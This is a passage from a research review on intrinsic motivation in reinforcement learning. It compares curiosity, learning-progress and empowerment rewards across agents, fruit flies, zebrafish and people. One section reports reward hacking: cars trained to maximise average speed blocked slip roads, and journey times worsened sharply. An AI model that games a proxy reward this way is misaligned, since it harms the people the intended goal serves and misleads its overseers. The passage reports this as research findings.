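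MAGELLAN was the only method that mastered all the goals without expert-defined groups of goals, and it performed about as well as a method that used them. All five methods rewarded absolute learning progress, so the differences came from how they estimated it. The comparison does not show whether a reward for intermediate difficulty would have done as well with an equally good estimator.

Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, describe MAGELLAN as a model of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. The agent monitors its skills through the estimator and exercises control by choosing goals. However, a skill that improves only after thousands of failures shows no progress at first, so an agent guided by estimates based on past progress practises it only through random choices.

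### What psychologists mean by competence

Self-determination theory, a psychological theory developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people have a basic need for competence and that intrinsically motivated people choose "optimal challenges", which are neither too easy nor too hard. The theory's main texts differ on how hard an optimal challenge is. One describes a preference for tasks with less than a 50% chance of success, while another says that people should succeed at the vast majority of tasks.

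Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the word "competence" in *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*. They found three meanings in the theory's main texts:

- **Effectance** is seeing that one's actions have effects, intended or not. A child who bangs a pan and hears a noise experiences effectance.
- **Task performance** is doing well at something one intended to do.
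- **Capacity growth** is noticing that one's skills are becoming stronger or more numerous.

Skill growth and good task performance don't always occur together. For example, a player who keeps dying in a very hard video game may feel their skills growing while still performing poorly, and someone who repeats an easy puzzle performs well without learning anything. Most questionnaire items about competence measure task performance. In the widely used general scales that Deterding and colleagues examined, only one item is about learning new skills.

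Their toy model compares task performance with capacity growth. If s(t) is the degree of success on attempt t, satisfaction is

- s(t) for task performance
- s(t) − s(t−1) for capacity growth.

Success improves with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. With their settings, a learning curve that starts at b and approaches 1 can be written as s(t) = 1 − 2(1 − b)/(1 + e^(0.2t)). The starting value b is 1 for a very easy task, 0.5 for a moderate one and 0.1 for a very hard one.

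If task performance is the reward, the easiest task is always the most satisfying, so people would have no reason to seek a challenge. Effectance does not give them a reason either, since easy actions also have effects. If capacity growth is the reward, one round of practice adds 0.09 on the very hard task, 0.05 on the moderate task and nothing on the easy one. The best choice is therefore the hardest task the person can learn. After eight rounds, the next round on the very hard task would add only 0.047, so switching to a new moderate task becomes better.

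Deterding and colleagues conclude that, on tasks people can learn, only capacity growth fits the claim that the need for competence pushes people to extend their abilities. But the preference for the hardest task depends on assuming that people learn all tasks at the same rate. If they learn the hardest task a quarter as fast (0.05 instead of 0.2 in the formula), the first round adds only 0.02 and the preference shifts to the moderate task. Rewarding learning progress can thus produce a preference for intermediate difficulty without a separate reward for that difficulty.

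The toy model also leaves out a stricter kind of task performance, doing well at something that demands skill. Deterding and colleagues note that this kind of performance might lead to different predictions.

### Matching the meanings to rewards

Lintunen and colleagues used an earlier version of this analysis, which included a fourth facet, skill use. This facet meant the chance to use a skill or the awareness of using one. They matched each facet to existing machine learning rewards.

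| Facet | Example | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | RIDE | Changing features that the agent can affect, with less reward for familiar states |
| Skill use | DIAYN | Reaching states that reveal which skill is in use |
| Task performance | RIG | Getting close to a goal that the agent set itself |
| Task performance that demands skill | CURIOUS | Learning progress |
| Capacity growth: stronger skills | CURIOUS and similar systems | Learning progress |
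| Capacity growth: more skills | Variational intrinsic control | Using many distinguishable skills |

Lintunen and colleagues also include learning progress in their account of skill use, as a way to find good opportunities to practise. They regard its fit with several facets of competence as support for treating competence as a single need. If an agent prefers tasks where it is improving, we therefore cannot tell from that preference which of those facets it represents.

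Some of the matches are loose. RIG (Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals) samples its goals from a model of what it has seen, and its reward only guides how it pursues them. An agent could earn the same kind of reward by choosing goals it has almost reached, which would make it a success-seeker. DIAYN picks its skills at random, so it has no preference about which to practise.

Lintunen and colleagues leave simulations of these rewards to future work, and Deterding and colleagues plotted equations without training any agents. No one appears to have simulated all four facets side by side yet. Linke and colleagues compared related rewards, as did Santucci and colleagues, but neither study included rewards for all the facets.

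Such a simulation would need tasks on which the facets lead to different choices. In the earlier four-task example, an agent seeking task performance would favour A, and one seeking capacity growth would favour C. It is unclear which task an effectance-seeking agent would choose, because success rates do not measure how much an action changes the world. Adding a lever that moves many objects but achieves no goal would give this agent an option that the other two would ignore.

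## Scoring recorded behaviour under several intrinsic rewards

Training a new agent for every reward takes a lot of computing time, and if training goes badly, researchers can learn little about the reward from the agent's behaviour. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) used less computing time by recording a fixed group of agents once. They then calculated how each recording would score under several intrinsic rewards, whatever the agent's own reward had been. From the scores, they predicted that two of the rewards would have similar effects if agents were trained on them.

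### The recordings

Matusch and colleagues recorded seven agents. One did nothing, one acted at random, and one was a PPO agent with only a task reward. The other four were ICM and RND agents, each with and without the task reward.

Each agent played three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) for 100 million frames per game. Minecraft, where the task was to collect wood, ran more slowly, so the researchers left out the two ICM agents and recorded 12 million frames for each of the others. This gave 26 pairs of agent and game, more than 2.1 billion steps and about 9 terabytes of data.

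### From images to scores

The method first turns each recording into a table of counts:

1. Convert every frame to shades of grey and shrink it to 8 × 8 pixels.
2. Replace each pixel's brightness with one of four levels. The cut-offs are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of that pixel's distinct values across all agents in the game.
3. Give each distinct small image a number and treat it as a state.
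4. For each agent, count how often each action in each image led to each next image.

The scores come from these counts.

**Input entropy** is −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of frames that show image s. It equals the average novelty of the agent's frames when novelty is calculated from the whole recording.

**Information gain** measures how much the recording narrows a learner's beliefs about what follows each action. The learner starts with a Dirichlet distribution that treats all possible sets of outcome probabilities as equally likely, and the score is how much the distribution's entropy falls. Matusch and colleagues counted each distinct transition only once, so repeating a transition did not change the score.

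**Empowerment** is H(A|S) − H(A|S,S′), the amount by which knowing the next image reduces uncertainty about the agent's action in the current one. This is realised empowerment, the control an agent actually uses. In the earlier hub with four buttons and four exits, an agent that presses all the buttons equally often scores ln 4, while one that always presses the same button scores 0, although both have the same control available.

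**Human similarity** is the number of distinct images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. If the players saw 100 images, the agent saw 1,000, and both saw 50 of the same images, the score is 50/1,050, or about 0.05. The human recordings had about 250,000 frames for each Atari game and 460,000 for Minecraft.

### The correlations

Matusch and colleagues then calculated correlations over the 26 pairs:

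| | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.95 | | |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.55 | |
| Human similarity | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

"Evaluating Agents without Rewards" concluded that training on input entropy or information gain would probably have similar effects, and that adding empowerment to either might be useful. Human similarity correlated with task reward at 0.67, and more strongly with input entropy and information gain. The paper therefore recommended intrinsic rewards for building agents that behave like human players.

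The method's main advantage is speed, because a researcher with a new reward formula can score all 26 recordings without training an agent. Matusch and colleagues made the data and code public so that others could score the same behaviour. The method also keeps researchers from mistaking a failure of training for an effect of the reward. It is better suited to describing what existing agents did than to predicting what new agents would do.

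### Why similar scores may not mean similar agents

Agents that behave differently can still get identical scores. The two agents described earlier, which circle a ring of rooms in opposite directions, would match on all three scores. They have equal input entropy and make the same number of distinct transitions. Both also have a realised empowerment of 0, because each always takes the same action in a given room.

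The recordings also contain no agent trained to maximise information gain or empowerment. Training on a reward can produce behaviour that none of the recorded agents showed, and two rewards that were correlated in the recordings may not be correlated for that behaviour.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied this problem with task rewards. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short journey times as long as the cars drove like people. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, which let motorway traffic move freely. The reward for short journeys fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In the other four environments tested, optimising a correlated reward also made the intended reward fall below its starting level.

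They also proved a limit on how far two rewards can separate, which depends on how much the new behaviour differs from the old. Suppose two rewards have a correlation of 0.95 over everything an old agent did, and a new agent spends all its time on something the old agent did only 1% of the time. If the first reward is two standard deviations above average there, the second can still be more than one standard deviation below average. The correlation doesn't limit how far the rewards can separate on behaviour the old agent never showed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also makes this point.

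The figure of 0.95 from Matusch and colleagues supports even less, because it compares totals for whole recordings instead of rewards for individual actions.

A high correlation can guarantee similar results under stricter conditions. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced EPIC, the distance between rewards described earlier, and proved that it limits how much return an agent can lose by training on one reward instead of the other, if the data cover the transitions that both fully trained agents would make. The limit can be very loose. If every reward is either 1 or −1, γ = 0.99 and the correlation is 0.95, the formula gives a limit of at least 253, even though no agent can lose more than 200.

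Experiments with trained agents also count against the prediction. Gruaz and colleagues found that novelty and information-gain agents ended up behaving differently in small worlds. *From Curiosity to Competence* reports that information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty, both with exact counts and with neural networks.

### One idle agent and a few games

The agent that did nothing had the lowest input entropy, information gain and empowerment in every game. A single agent at the bottom of every scale can produce a positive correlation between the scores even if they rank the other agents differently. The table compares the published correlations with those recalculated from the published scores after excluding the idle agent.

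| Game | Entropy and information gain: all agents | Without idle agent | Entropy and empowerment: all agents | Without idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.29 |
| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | −0.81 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.49 | −0.82 |

When the idle agent is excluded, input entropy still correlates with information gain, but its correlation with empowerment becomes negative in three of the four games. The remaining agents with more varied images usually had lower empowerment scores. The correlation between input entropy and human similarity can also depend heavily on the idle agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, it falls from 0.83 to 0.05 without that agent.

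These figures come from only six agents per Atari game and four in Minecraft. Even with the idle agent included, Matusch and colleagues considered the samples for individual games too small for statistical significance and reported those correlations only for exploratory analysis. The correlations over all 26 pairs were significant at the 5% level, but the pairs are not independent because the same types of agent appear in several games.

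### How the scoring affects the result

The high correlation between input entropy and information gain partly reflects how Matusch and colleagues calculated information gain. They counted each distinct transition once, and an agent that sees more distinct images usually makes more distinct transitions, so both scores rise. They chose this method because the games seemed nearly deterministic, with more than 80% of the recorded combinations of image and action having only one next image. That figure overstates how predictable the games were, because a combination that occurs once can have only one outcome.

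Using the full counts instead changed the correlation between information gain and human similarity from 0.79 to −0.36. Two simpler formulas, based on the logarithm and the square root of the counts, both gave 0.84. When the measure of human similarity also accounted for how often each image appeared, its correlation with task reward fell from 0.67 to 0.26, and its correlation with input entropy fell from 0.89 to 0.77.

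These two rewards are also hard to tell apart in nearly deterministic games, because such games have few random outcomes to keep an entropy reward high after information gain has faded.

The coarse images cause a different problem in Minecraft, where the random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain. Turning the camera at random produces many different images without the agent going anywhere interesting. The random agent's input entropy was 16.23, close to the maximum of ln 12,000,000 ≈ 16.30 for 12 million frames that are all different. The RND agent without a task reward had an input entropy of 14.80, the lowest of the four active agents, although it was the only one trained purely to explore.

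The random agent also had the lowest empowerment of the four, but this may be largely because empowerment was calculated from counts. If an image appears only once, the recording contains only one action for it, so H(A|S) is 0 and the image adds nothing to empowerment. An agent that keeps seeing new images will have a low score even if its actions have large and reliable effects. This could also explain some of the negative correlations in the table.

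Matusch and colleagues suggest that neural networks could learn to group images by meaning. They expect that this would reduce the random agent's information gain in Minecraft.

### Later studies of stored behaviour

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) scored recordings from Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, under the same three headings. They described each state by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy, so seeing the same tree from a slightly different angle did not count as a new state.

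They trained 13 agents on each of three rewards: the entropy-based APT; NovelD, which is based on changes in novelty and which they treat as a form of information gain; and a task reward for survival and achievements. The APT agents scored lower than the other trained agents on information gain, empowerment and even entropy. The NovelD agents had higher information gain than the task-reward agents but about the same entropy and empowerment.

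An agent trained on a reward thus does not necessarily score highest on the quantity that the reward is meant to increase. One possible reason is that APT measures variety in a network's features, whereas the score measured variety in the researchers' own list of states. The APT agents may also have learned poorly from their reward.

Researchers have also scored language-model agents, which use websites and software tools through text. Different sentences can describe the same state, so counting exact text has much the same problem as counting images. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, trained networks to represent similar descriptions similarly. In a small grid world with reworded descriptions, their empowerment estimates had an average error of 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting.

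On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, task reward had a rank correlation of 0.71 with realised empowerment and −0.71 with the entropy of the states visited. The stronger models made fewer distinct tool calls, so more varied behaviour indicated a weaker agent. These results contrast with those from Atari, but they come from only three models in two kinds of customer service. In one of the two, the smaller models invented many invalid tool calls, and the varied error messages raised their empowerment scores. The random agent in Minecraft also scored higher because of variety that had little to do with useful activity.

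Scores for whole recordings can hide what an agent prefers at each decision. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) scored individual choices in *Little Alchemy 2*, a game where players combine elements to make new ones. They gave each available element one value for uncertainty, based on how rarely the player had used it, and another for empowerment, based on how many further combinations it was likely to open up. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each value predicted the choice. Because the regression includes both values, it can separate their effects even when they are correlated, provided they differ often enough.

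Pan and colleagues also varied the temperature of three language models, a setting that controls how random their outputs are. Higher temperatures increased the weight of uncertainty in the models' choices but had no clear effect on the weight of empowerment. The models' training had not changed, so a high uncertainty score is weak evidence that an agent was trained to seek uncertainty.

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates the greatest empowerment an agent could have in each state, using only stored data. The method learns a set of skills and predicts where each would lead, without running them. In a maze, the estimate was highest at junctions and lower in dead ends. When a robot arm lifted a block, the estimate fell, because the gripper had to stay closed to keep control of the block.

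Four other ways of estimating empowerment gave very different maps of the same data. One was close to its maximum almost everywhere, and another produced values with virtually no upper limit. Garg and colleagues could not calculate the true values, so they judged the maps by whether they looked reasonable. Two scores meant to measure the same reward may therefore disagree because they were estimated differently.

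Garg and colleagues then used their empowerment estimate to train new agents on tasks with rare rewards. They rewarded each action according to the highest empowerment reached at any point in the same run, so agents lost no reward by leaving a place where they had more control. Rewarding empowerment directly could have kept the agents in such places. With five seeds per setting, the method improved learning on five combinations of task and stored data and made little difference on the others.

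Stored data could also provide a more direct test of the 2020 prediction. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022) collected data with nine exploration methods, labelled every stored transition with a chosen reward and trained new agents on the labelled data. Researchers could label the same data once with novelty and once with information gain, train agents on each version and compare their behaviour. Agents trained this way usually have to stay close to the actions in the data, so the test could miss differences that appear only when agents explore for themselves.

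## Comparing simulated agents with animals and people

Researchers cannot directly observe the reward behind an animal's behaviour, but they can train simulated agents on several candidate rewards, put them in the situation the animal faced and see which agents behave most like it. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) did this for fruit flies with 20 intrinsic rewards. The agents all had the same simulated body, basic network design and training budget, so the study also bears on whether different rewards produce visibly different behaviour.

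### Twenty rewards in one fly body

The fly data came from an earlier experiment by Brezovec and colleagues. Nine flies walked on air-supported balls in darkness for 30 minutes each, with their heads held still, while the researchers recorded activity across their brains. The flies had no task, yet they made 3,786 sharp turns. Activity in one brain region, the inferior posterior slope, weakly predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds in advance.

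Kutscher and colleagues used a physical simulation of a fly's body. Ten times a second, the agent picks one of seven movements: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. A fixed controller then moves the legs, so the reward affects only which movements the agent picks.

The agents trained for 50 million decisions in arenas with obstacles and smells. Seven of the rewards belonged to the curiosity family, three to entropy and ten to competency. The researchers then froze each policy, switched off the agent's vision and smell, and recorded nine 30-minute runs on a virtual ball.

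They counted a turn whenever the turning speed peaked above 200 degrees per second, and summarised each run by its turning bias, ln(N_R/N_L), where N_R and N_L are the numbers of right and left turns. Equal numbers give a bias of 0, and a fly with 519 right turns and 222 left turns has a bias of 0.85.

### Agents that turned one way or not at all

Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction. The RND and ProtoRL agents and one of the four empowerment agents made no turns in 270 minutes. The ICM, disagreement and variational intrinsic control agents turned only right, while the DADS agent and a variant of it turned only left. An agent rewarded for increases in its estimated empowerment also turned only right, about 499 times a minute, which suggests it was spinning constantly. The flies averaged about 15 turns a minute.

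These differences are striking, but Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent with only one seed. None of the reward formulas favours left over right, so chance probably determined which way the one-sided agents turned, and it may also have determined whether some agents turned at all. One-sided turning is not unique to intrinsic rewards, because an agent with a task reward for finding a smell also turned only right.

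The training schedule may also have weakened some of the rewards. After each batch of experience, the policy could receive up to 500 updates, while most of the networks that calculated the rewards received one. An agent rewarded for prediction error may therefore have learned from the errors of a poor predictor.

### Why average movement could not separate the candidates

The table compares the flies with some of the agents that turned both ways. The last two columns show how accurately two classifiers predicted the direction of each turn from data from 8 to 15 seconds before it. One classifier used the average walking and turning speeds, and the other used activity in the fly's brain region or the agent's network. Accuracy was calculated separately for left and right turns and then averaged, so guessing gives 50%.

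| | Left turns | Right turns | Turning bias: mean ± SD | Predicted from movement | Predicted from internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 0.17 ± 1.90 | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | −0.37 ± 2.27 | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Never Give Up | 76 | 121 | 0.38 ± 1.46 (six runs) | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Learning progress | 10,320 | 295 | −3.78 ± 0.96 | 72.4% | 60.3% |
| MAX | 4 | 18,486 | 5.14 (one run) | 92.2% | 50.0% |
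| APT | 252 | 534 | 0.79 ± 0.27 | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| Contrastive successor features | 1,830 | 280 | −1.84 ± 1.03 | 59.0% | 52.7% |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 195 | 189 | −0.05 ± 0.34 | 52.3% | 53.9% |

All five untrained networks in the study were closer to the flies' average turning bias (within 0.3) than DIAYN was (0.54 away). But an average near zero can come from individuals that turn both ways equally often, or from a mixture of left-turners and right-turners. The flies were a mixture, with one making 140 left turns and 2 right turns, and another making 27 left turns and 543 right turns. The untrained networks had a bias near zero in most runs.

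Predictable movement was also a poor guide to whether an agent's internal activity could predict anything. MAX, which rewards disagreement among 32 models, had the most predictable turns, but its internal activity predicted nothing better than chance. Its 92.2% score for turn predictability depends on only four left turns.

Kutscher and colleagues therefore looked for an agent that resembled the flies in several ways at once. DIAYN's spread of turning biases was closest to the flies', and its internal activity predicted future turns. The ratio between the two kinds of prediction was about 1.1 for both DIAYN and the flies, although DIAYN's turns were much more predictable.

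Internal activity was also related to movement in similar ways in the flies and in DIAYN's network. In the flies, the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain region had a correlation of 0.19 with turning speed, and the sum had a correlation of 0.43 with forward speed. For the best-matching pair of signals in DIAYN's network, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 and 0.11 in the untrained network.

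### Why DIAYN resembled a population of flies

DIAYN's reward favours skills that an observer can tell apart, for example by their tendency to turn left or right. The researchers kept the same skill label throughout each 30-minute run, so DIAYN's nine runs showed nine skills. Contrastive successor features and the untrained DIAYN network also kept one label per run, but their turning biases varied much less, so training on DIAYN's reward contributed to the variation in DIAYN's runs.

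Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow one fairly fixed strategy, while the population explores widely. Individual flies have lasting preferences for left or right. On this account, one objective operating across the population could produce individuals that behave very differently from one another.

However, for the 14 rewards without skill labels, the comparison used nine runs of a single trained policy but nine different flies. Training nine agents per reward, each from a different seed, would be fairer. If some learning-progress agents turned mostly left and others mostly right, they could match the flies' spread without any reward for diversity.

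The flies' wide spread also depends heavily on the two flies with the strongest turning bias. Without them, the standard deviation calculated from the published turn counts falls from 1.90 to 0.42, close to the highest value for an untrained network, 0.39. Brezovec and colleagues attributed part of the flies' bias to small differences in how they mounted each fly on the ball.

Individual biases also make the predictions of future turns harder to interpret. Always guessing each fly's more common direction would be 61% accurate, not far below the 66.5% achieved using brain activity. The classifier was trained and tested on turns from the same flies, so some of its accuracy may have come from identifying individual flies.

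The same problem applies to DIAYN. Its network receives the skill label at every step, so the network's activity can reveal whether the current skill usually turns left or right. Signals from the simulated body alone predicted DIAYN's turns with 79.1% accuracy, only three percentage points lower than predictions from network activity. Accurate predictions from network activity are therefore weak evidence that the network was preparing a particular turn.

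### A reward designed for zebrafish

The fly study extended a method from *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how young zebrafish respond when swimming stops working. If researchers hold a fish's head still and swimming no longer changes what it sees, the fish struggles, becomes passive and later tries again.

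The simulated fish received a moving pattern as visual input and controlled five joints. Agents trained on ICM, RND, disagreement or learning progress tried different strategies for a while but settled into being always active or always passive. Keller and colleagues then tested a new reward, 3M-Progress, which works in four steps:

1. The agent first learns a model of a world where swimming works normally, and keeps a frozen copy of it.
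2. With its head fixed, the agent learns a second model of its new situation.
3. At each step, it measures the mismatch ε between the two models' predictions. The mismatch is large when the agent swims, because the old model predicts movement, and close to zero when it rests.
4. The reward is |ε̂ − ε|, where ε̂ is a running average of the mismatch.

Suppose the mismatch is 1 during swimming and 0 during rest. After a long rest, the running average is near 0, so starting to swim earns a reward of about 1. If the agent keeps swimming, the average rises and the reward fades. Stopping then earns about 1 again. The agent earns the most reward by alternating between swimming and rest. The reward doesn't disappear with learning because the old model never changes.

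Agents with this reward were switching regularly between activity and rest by 10 million steps. Their movement around each switch resembled that of 11 real fish, and their internal activity accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in the activity of the recorded brain cells.

This is good evidence that the reward can produce the fish's behaviour, but weaker evidence that fish use it, because Keller and colleagues designed the reward to cause stable switching. They also trained the first model on an agent that had learned to rest after regaining its position, so that the model covered both activity and rest. The fish study did not test DIAYN, and 3M-Progress was not among the 20 candidates in the fly study, so the two winning rewards have not been compared with each other.

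### Novelty in mazes of images

In studies of people, researchers often use small exact models instead of training neural networks. For each candidate reward, they calculate the probability that an agent with the same experience as a person would make each of that person's choices. If a novelty model gives three successive choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and a surprise model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the products are 0.15 and 0.08, so the three choices together are almost twice as likely under the novelty model. Because the probabilities are multiplied, small differences per choice can become strong evidence for one model over hundreds of choices.

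In *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues asked 12 people to find a goal image by clicking on one of four discs below each picture. Seven pictures formed a path to the goal, and three were traps that sent people back to the start. People first reached the goal after an average of 118 clicks, whereas choosing at random would have taken about 10,000 on average.

The candidate rewards lead to different predictions about how an agent will search. The traps soon become familiar, so an agent rewarded for novelty has a reason to head for the later pictures, even by a route it already knows. An agent rewarded for surprise prefers actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict, wherever they lead. A third model had no intrinsic reward but started with high estimates of the reward from every action, which also encourages trying new ones.

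During the first search, the best novelty model correctly predicted 51% of people's choices. The best surprise model predicted 46%, the best model with high starting expectations predicted 36%, and guessing would give 25%. The leading model also used surprise to speed up learning after unexpected events, rather than as a reward. This helped explain how quickly people adapted when the researchers secretly swapped two pictures.

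The same action always had the same result until the swap, so the experiment couldn't test whether people stay attracted to randomness. Modirshanechi and colleagues added such a test in their 61-state world. One action on the path to the goal led to one of 50 states at random. From each of those states, one action led back to the path and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

The 57 people in the analysis knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. They had to reach a goal five times, but the researchers made two of the goals almost impossible to reach, so each person kept finding the same goal. Those who found the 2-franc goal had a good reason to keep searching, unlike those who found the 4-franc goal.

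An information-gain agent should gradually visit the random region less often, while a surprise agent should keep returning to it. A novelty agent should also keep returning, because the region contains 50 of the 58 non-goal states and spreading visits evenly across them would mean spending 86% of its time there.

People in the 2-franc group searched for about as long in later rounds as in earlier ones, and some in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region. The novelty model fitted best overall and in each group, followed by information gain. It predicted just over 40% of choices in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Model recovery on simulated participants showed that the analysis could distinguish the candidate models.

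Poor learning probably does not explain the long searches. When asked to draw a map afterwards, 30 of the 57 people correctly reconstructed the whole path from the traps to the last state before the goal.

### Learning progress and the choice of what to practise

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 382 people who chose what to learn about instead of where to go. They guessed which foods different families of cartoon monsters liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random preferences that nobody could learn. After 15 practice guesses on each family, people made 250 more guesses, choosing a family freely each time.

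A person who seeks difficulty should end up with the random family, because it keeps the lowest success rate. A person who seeks learning progress should leave it for a family where practice helps. Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of each family as

U = w_PC · PC + w_LP · LP,

where PC is the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses, LP is the change in that share between the first and second parts of those guesses, and the weights vary from person to person. A negative w_PC means that the person prefers harder families.

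The model with both terms fitted better than either single-term model for more than 70% of people. Its average AIC (a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better) was 492, compared with 693 for random choice. At that score, the model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 38%, against 25% for random choice, so much of the behaviour remained unexplained.

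The better fit shows that people's choices were related to their progress, but not that everyone sought progress. The normalised progress weight averaged only 0.08 among people free to do as they liked and 0.06 among those told to prepare for a test, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. Many people therefore probably had negative weights, meaning they preferred families where their performance was not improving.

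The measure of progress was also noisy. If the model compares seven guesses with eight, chance alone makes the success rates on the random family differ by about 0.2 on average.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that two motives can guide exploration together. People stayed longer in an environment when they were making more learning progress there. When they moved on, both the learning progress they expected and the novelty of an environment's appearance influenced where they went.

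### Empowerment and open-ended games

Brändle and colleagues (2023) studied people playing an alchemy game like the one Pan and colleagues gave to language models. According to Lidayan and colleagues' summary, adults tried to maximise empowerment by creating elements that made more reactions available. A player seeking uncertainty would favour rarely used elements. However, a player who wanted to discover as many elements as possible might make the same choices as one seeking empowerment.

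Lidayan and colleagues compared the behaviour of people and agents in the game Crafter. They analysed play by 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who could play for up to 20 minutes without a goal or score. On average, the adults took more than 2,700 actions and the children more than 1,300, while each agent trained for a million steps.

Adults did better than the APT and NovelD agents on all five measures of exploration, which covered the share of the map visited and the variety and difficulty of achievements. Children did about as well as the NovelD agents, except that they covered more of the map. Achievements correlated with entropy and empowerment in both adults and children, but with information gain only in adults.

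Lidayan and colleagues suggest that empowerment helps to drive human exploration. They did not train an empowerment agent, so their evidence is weaker than a comparison with simulated choices would be. A skilled player who wanted tools would also gain more control over the world. The participants also had prior knowledge, and 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft.

### Why the answers differ

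The experiments name different rewards partly because they tested different candidates. The table shows the three that fitted models to individual choices.

| Study | What people chose | Intrinsic rewards compared | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The next picture, almost always with predictable results | Novelty, surprise | Novelty |
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | The next picture, with a random region | Novelty, surprise, information gain | Novelty |
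| Ten and colleagues | Which activity to practise | Success rate, learning progress | Both together |

The first two studies did not test a reward for improving at a task, so their results don't contradict the third. In the third, adding a term for familiarity did not remove the effects of success and progress. But Ten and colleagues left the term out of their main model because familiarity depended only on a person's past choices, so using it to explain those choices would be circular.

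Instructions can also change the apparent motive. People told to prepare for a test spent 37% of their free choices on the unlearnable family, while people free to choose as they liked spent 23%. The test group's average weight on success was −0.23, compared with 0.26 for the other group, so the test group leaned towards harder families. The weight on progress barely differed between the groups. Searching for money in the picture mazes may also have led people to explore in ways they would not in free play.

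Even studies of the same reward may use different formulas. *The Curious U* notes that learning progress has no standard definition. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for using the size of a change in performance, whether performance improves or worsens, and call for new experiments to distinguish the versions. CURIOUS and MAGELLAN both use the size of the change.

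### What a good fit can establish

A good fit can show that one candidate reward describes behaviour better than the others, but it cannot rule out a reward that nobody tested. Modirshanechi and colleagues used about 30 parameters and described their model as a tool for summarising data, without claiming that it captured the true thought process.

How well a model fits behavior depends on its learning and choice rules as well as its reward. Xu and colleagues found that habits learned from past outcomes influenced people's choices more than planning did. If a model assumes too much planning, the wrong reward may appear to fit best because it compensates for that mistake. Comparing rewards under the same learning and choice rules reduces this problem, but those rules may still suit one reward better than another.

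Researchers could run a stronger test by changing the world and predicting how behaviour should change with it. For example, they could shrink the random region in the picture maze from 50 states to two. An agent that spread its visits evenly over the non-goal states would then spend about 20% of its time there instead of 86%. A surprise agent would still have a lasting reason to go there, because the outcomes of all other actions would be predictable. Gruaz and colleagues' environment generator could help find other worlds where the candidates differ most.

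Natural behaviour is harder to interpret because researchers cannot choose which options are available. A fly walking in darkness might be exploring, looking for food or trying to escape, and only the first would require an intrinsic reward. Reward shaping also remains a problem, because two rewards with the same best policy may produce identical recordings of behaviour. Brain recordings can help researchers tell the candidate rewards apart if the comparison rules out simpler explanations, such as body posture or the identity of the animal.

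### Different individuals, possibly the same reward

People who behave differently may still be driven by the same intrinsic reward. In the first maze experiment, people took between 34 and 214 clicks to first find the goal. Some of that variation could come from luck, because an early wrong turn changes which pictures are familiar and therefore what a novelty seeker does next.

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted their novelty model to two thirds of the participants at a time and tested it on the rest. It predicted every person's choices better than chance, although its only information about that person was their earlier choices and which goal they had found. A shared reward can explain part of the behaviour of people with different histories. Other models fitted some people better, so the result doesn't show that everyone had the same motive.

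Ten and colleagues found differences that are harder to attribute to luck alone. They compared people whose choices mainly followed learning progress with people who mainly sought low success rates. About 64% of the first group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the second. The first group also spent less time on the random family, as expected from their fitted weights. But the researchers estimated those weights from the same choices, so the weights could partly reflect chance events in a single session.

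To separate a lasting difference in motive from a difference in experience, researchers could test the same people in a second world and see whether the weights from the first predict their choices there. They could also simulate many agents with one shared reward and check whether the agents vary as much as the people do. For the flies, they could train agents from many random seeds for each reward and retest the same flies after remounting them on the ball.
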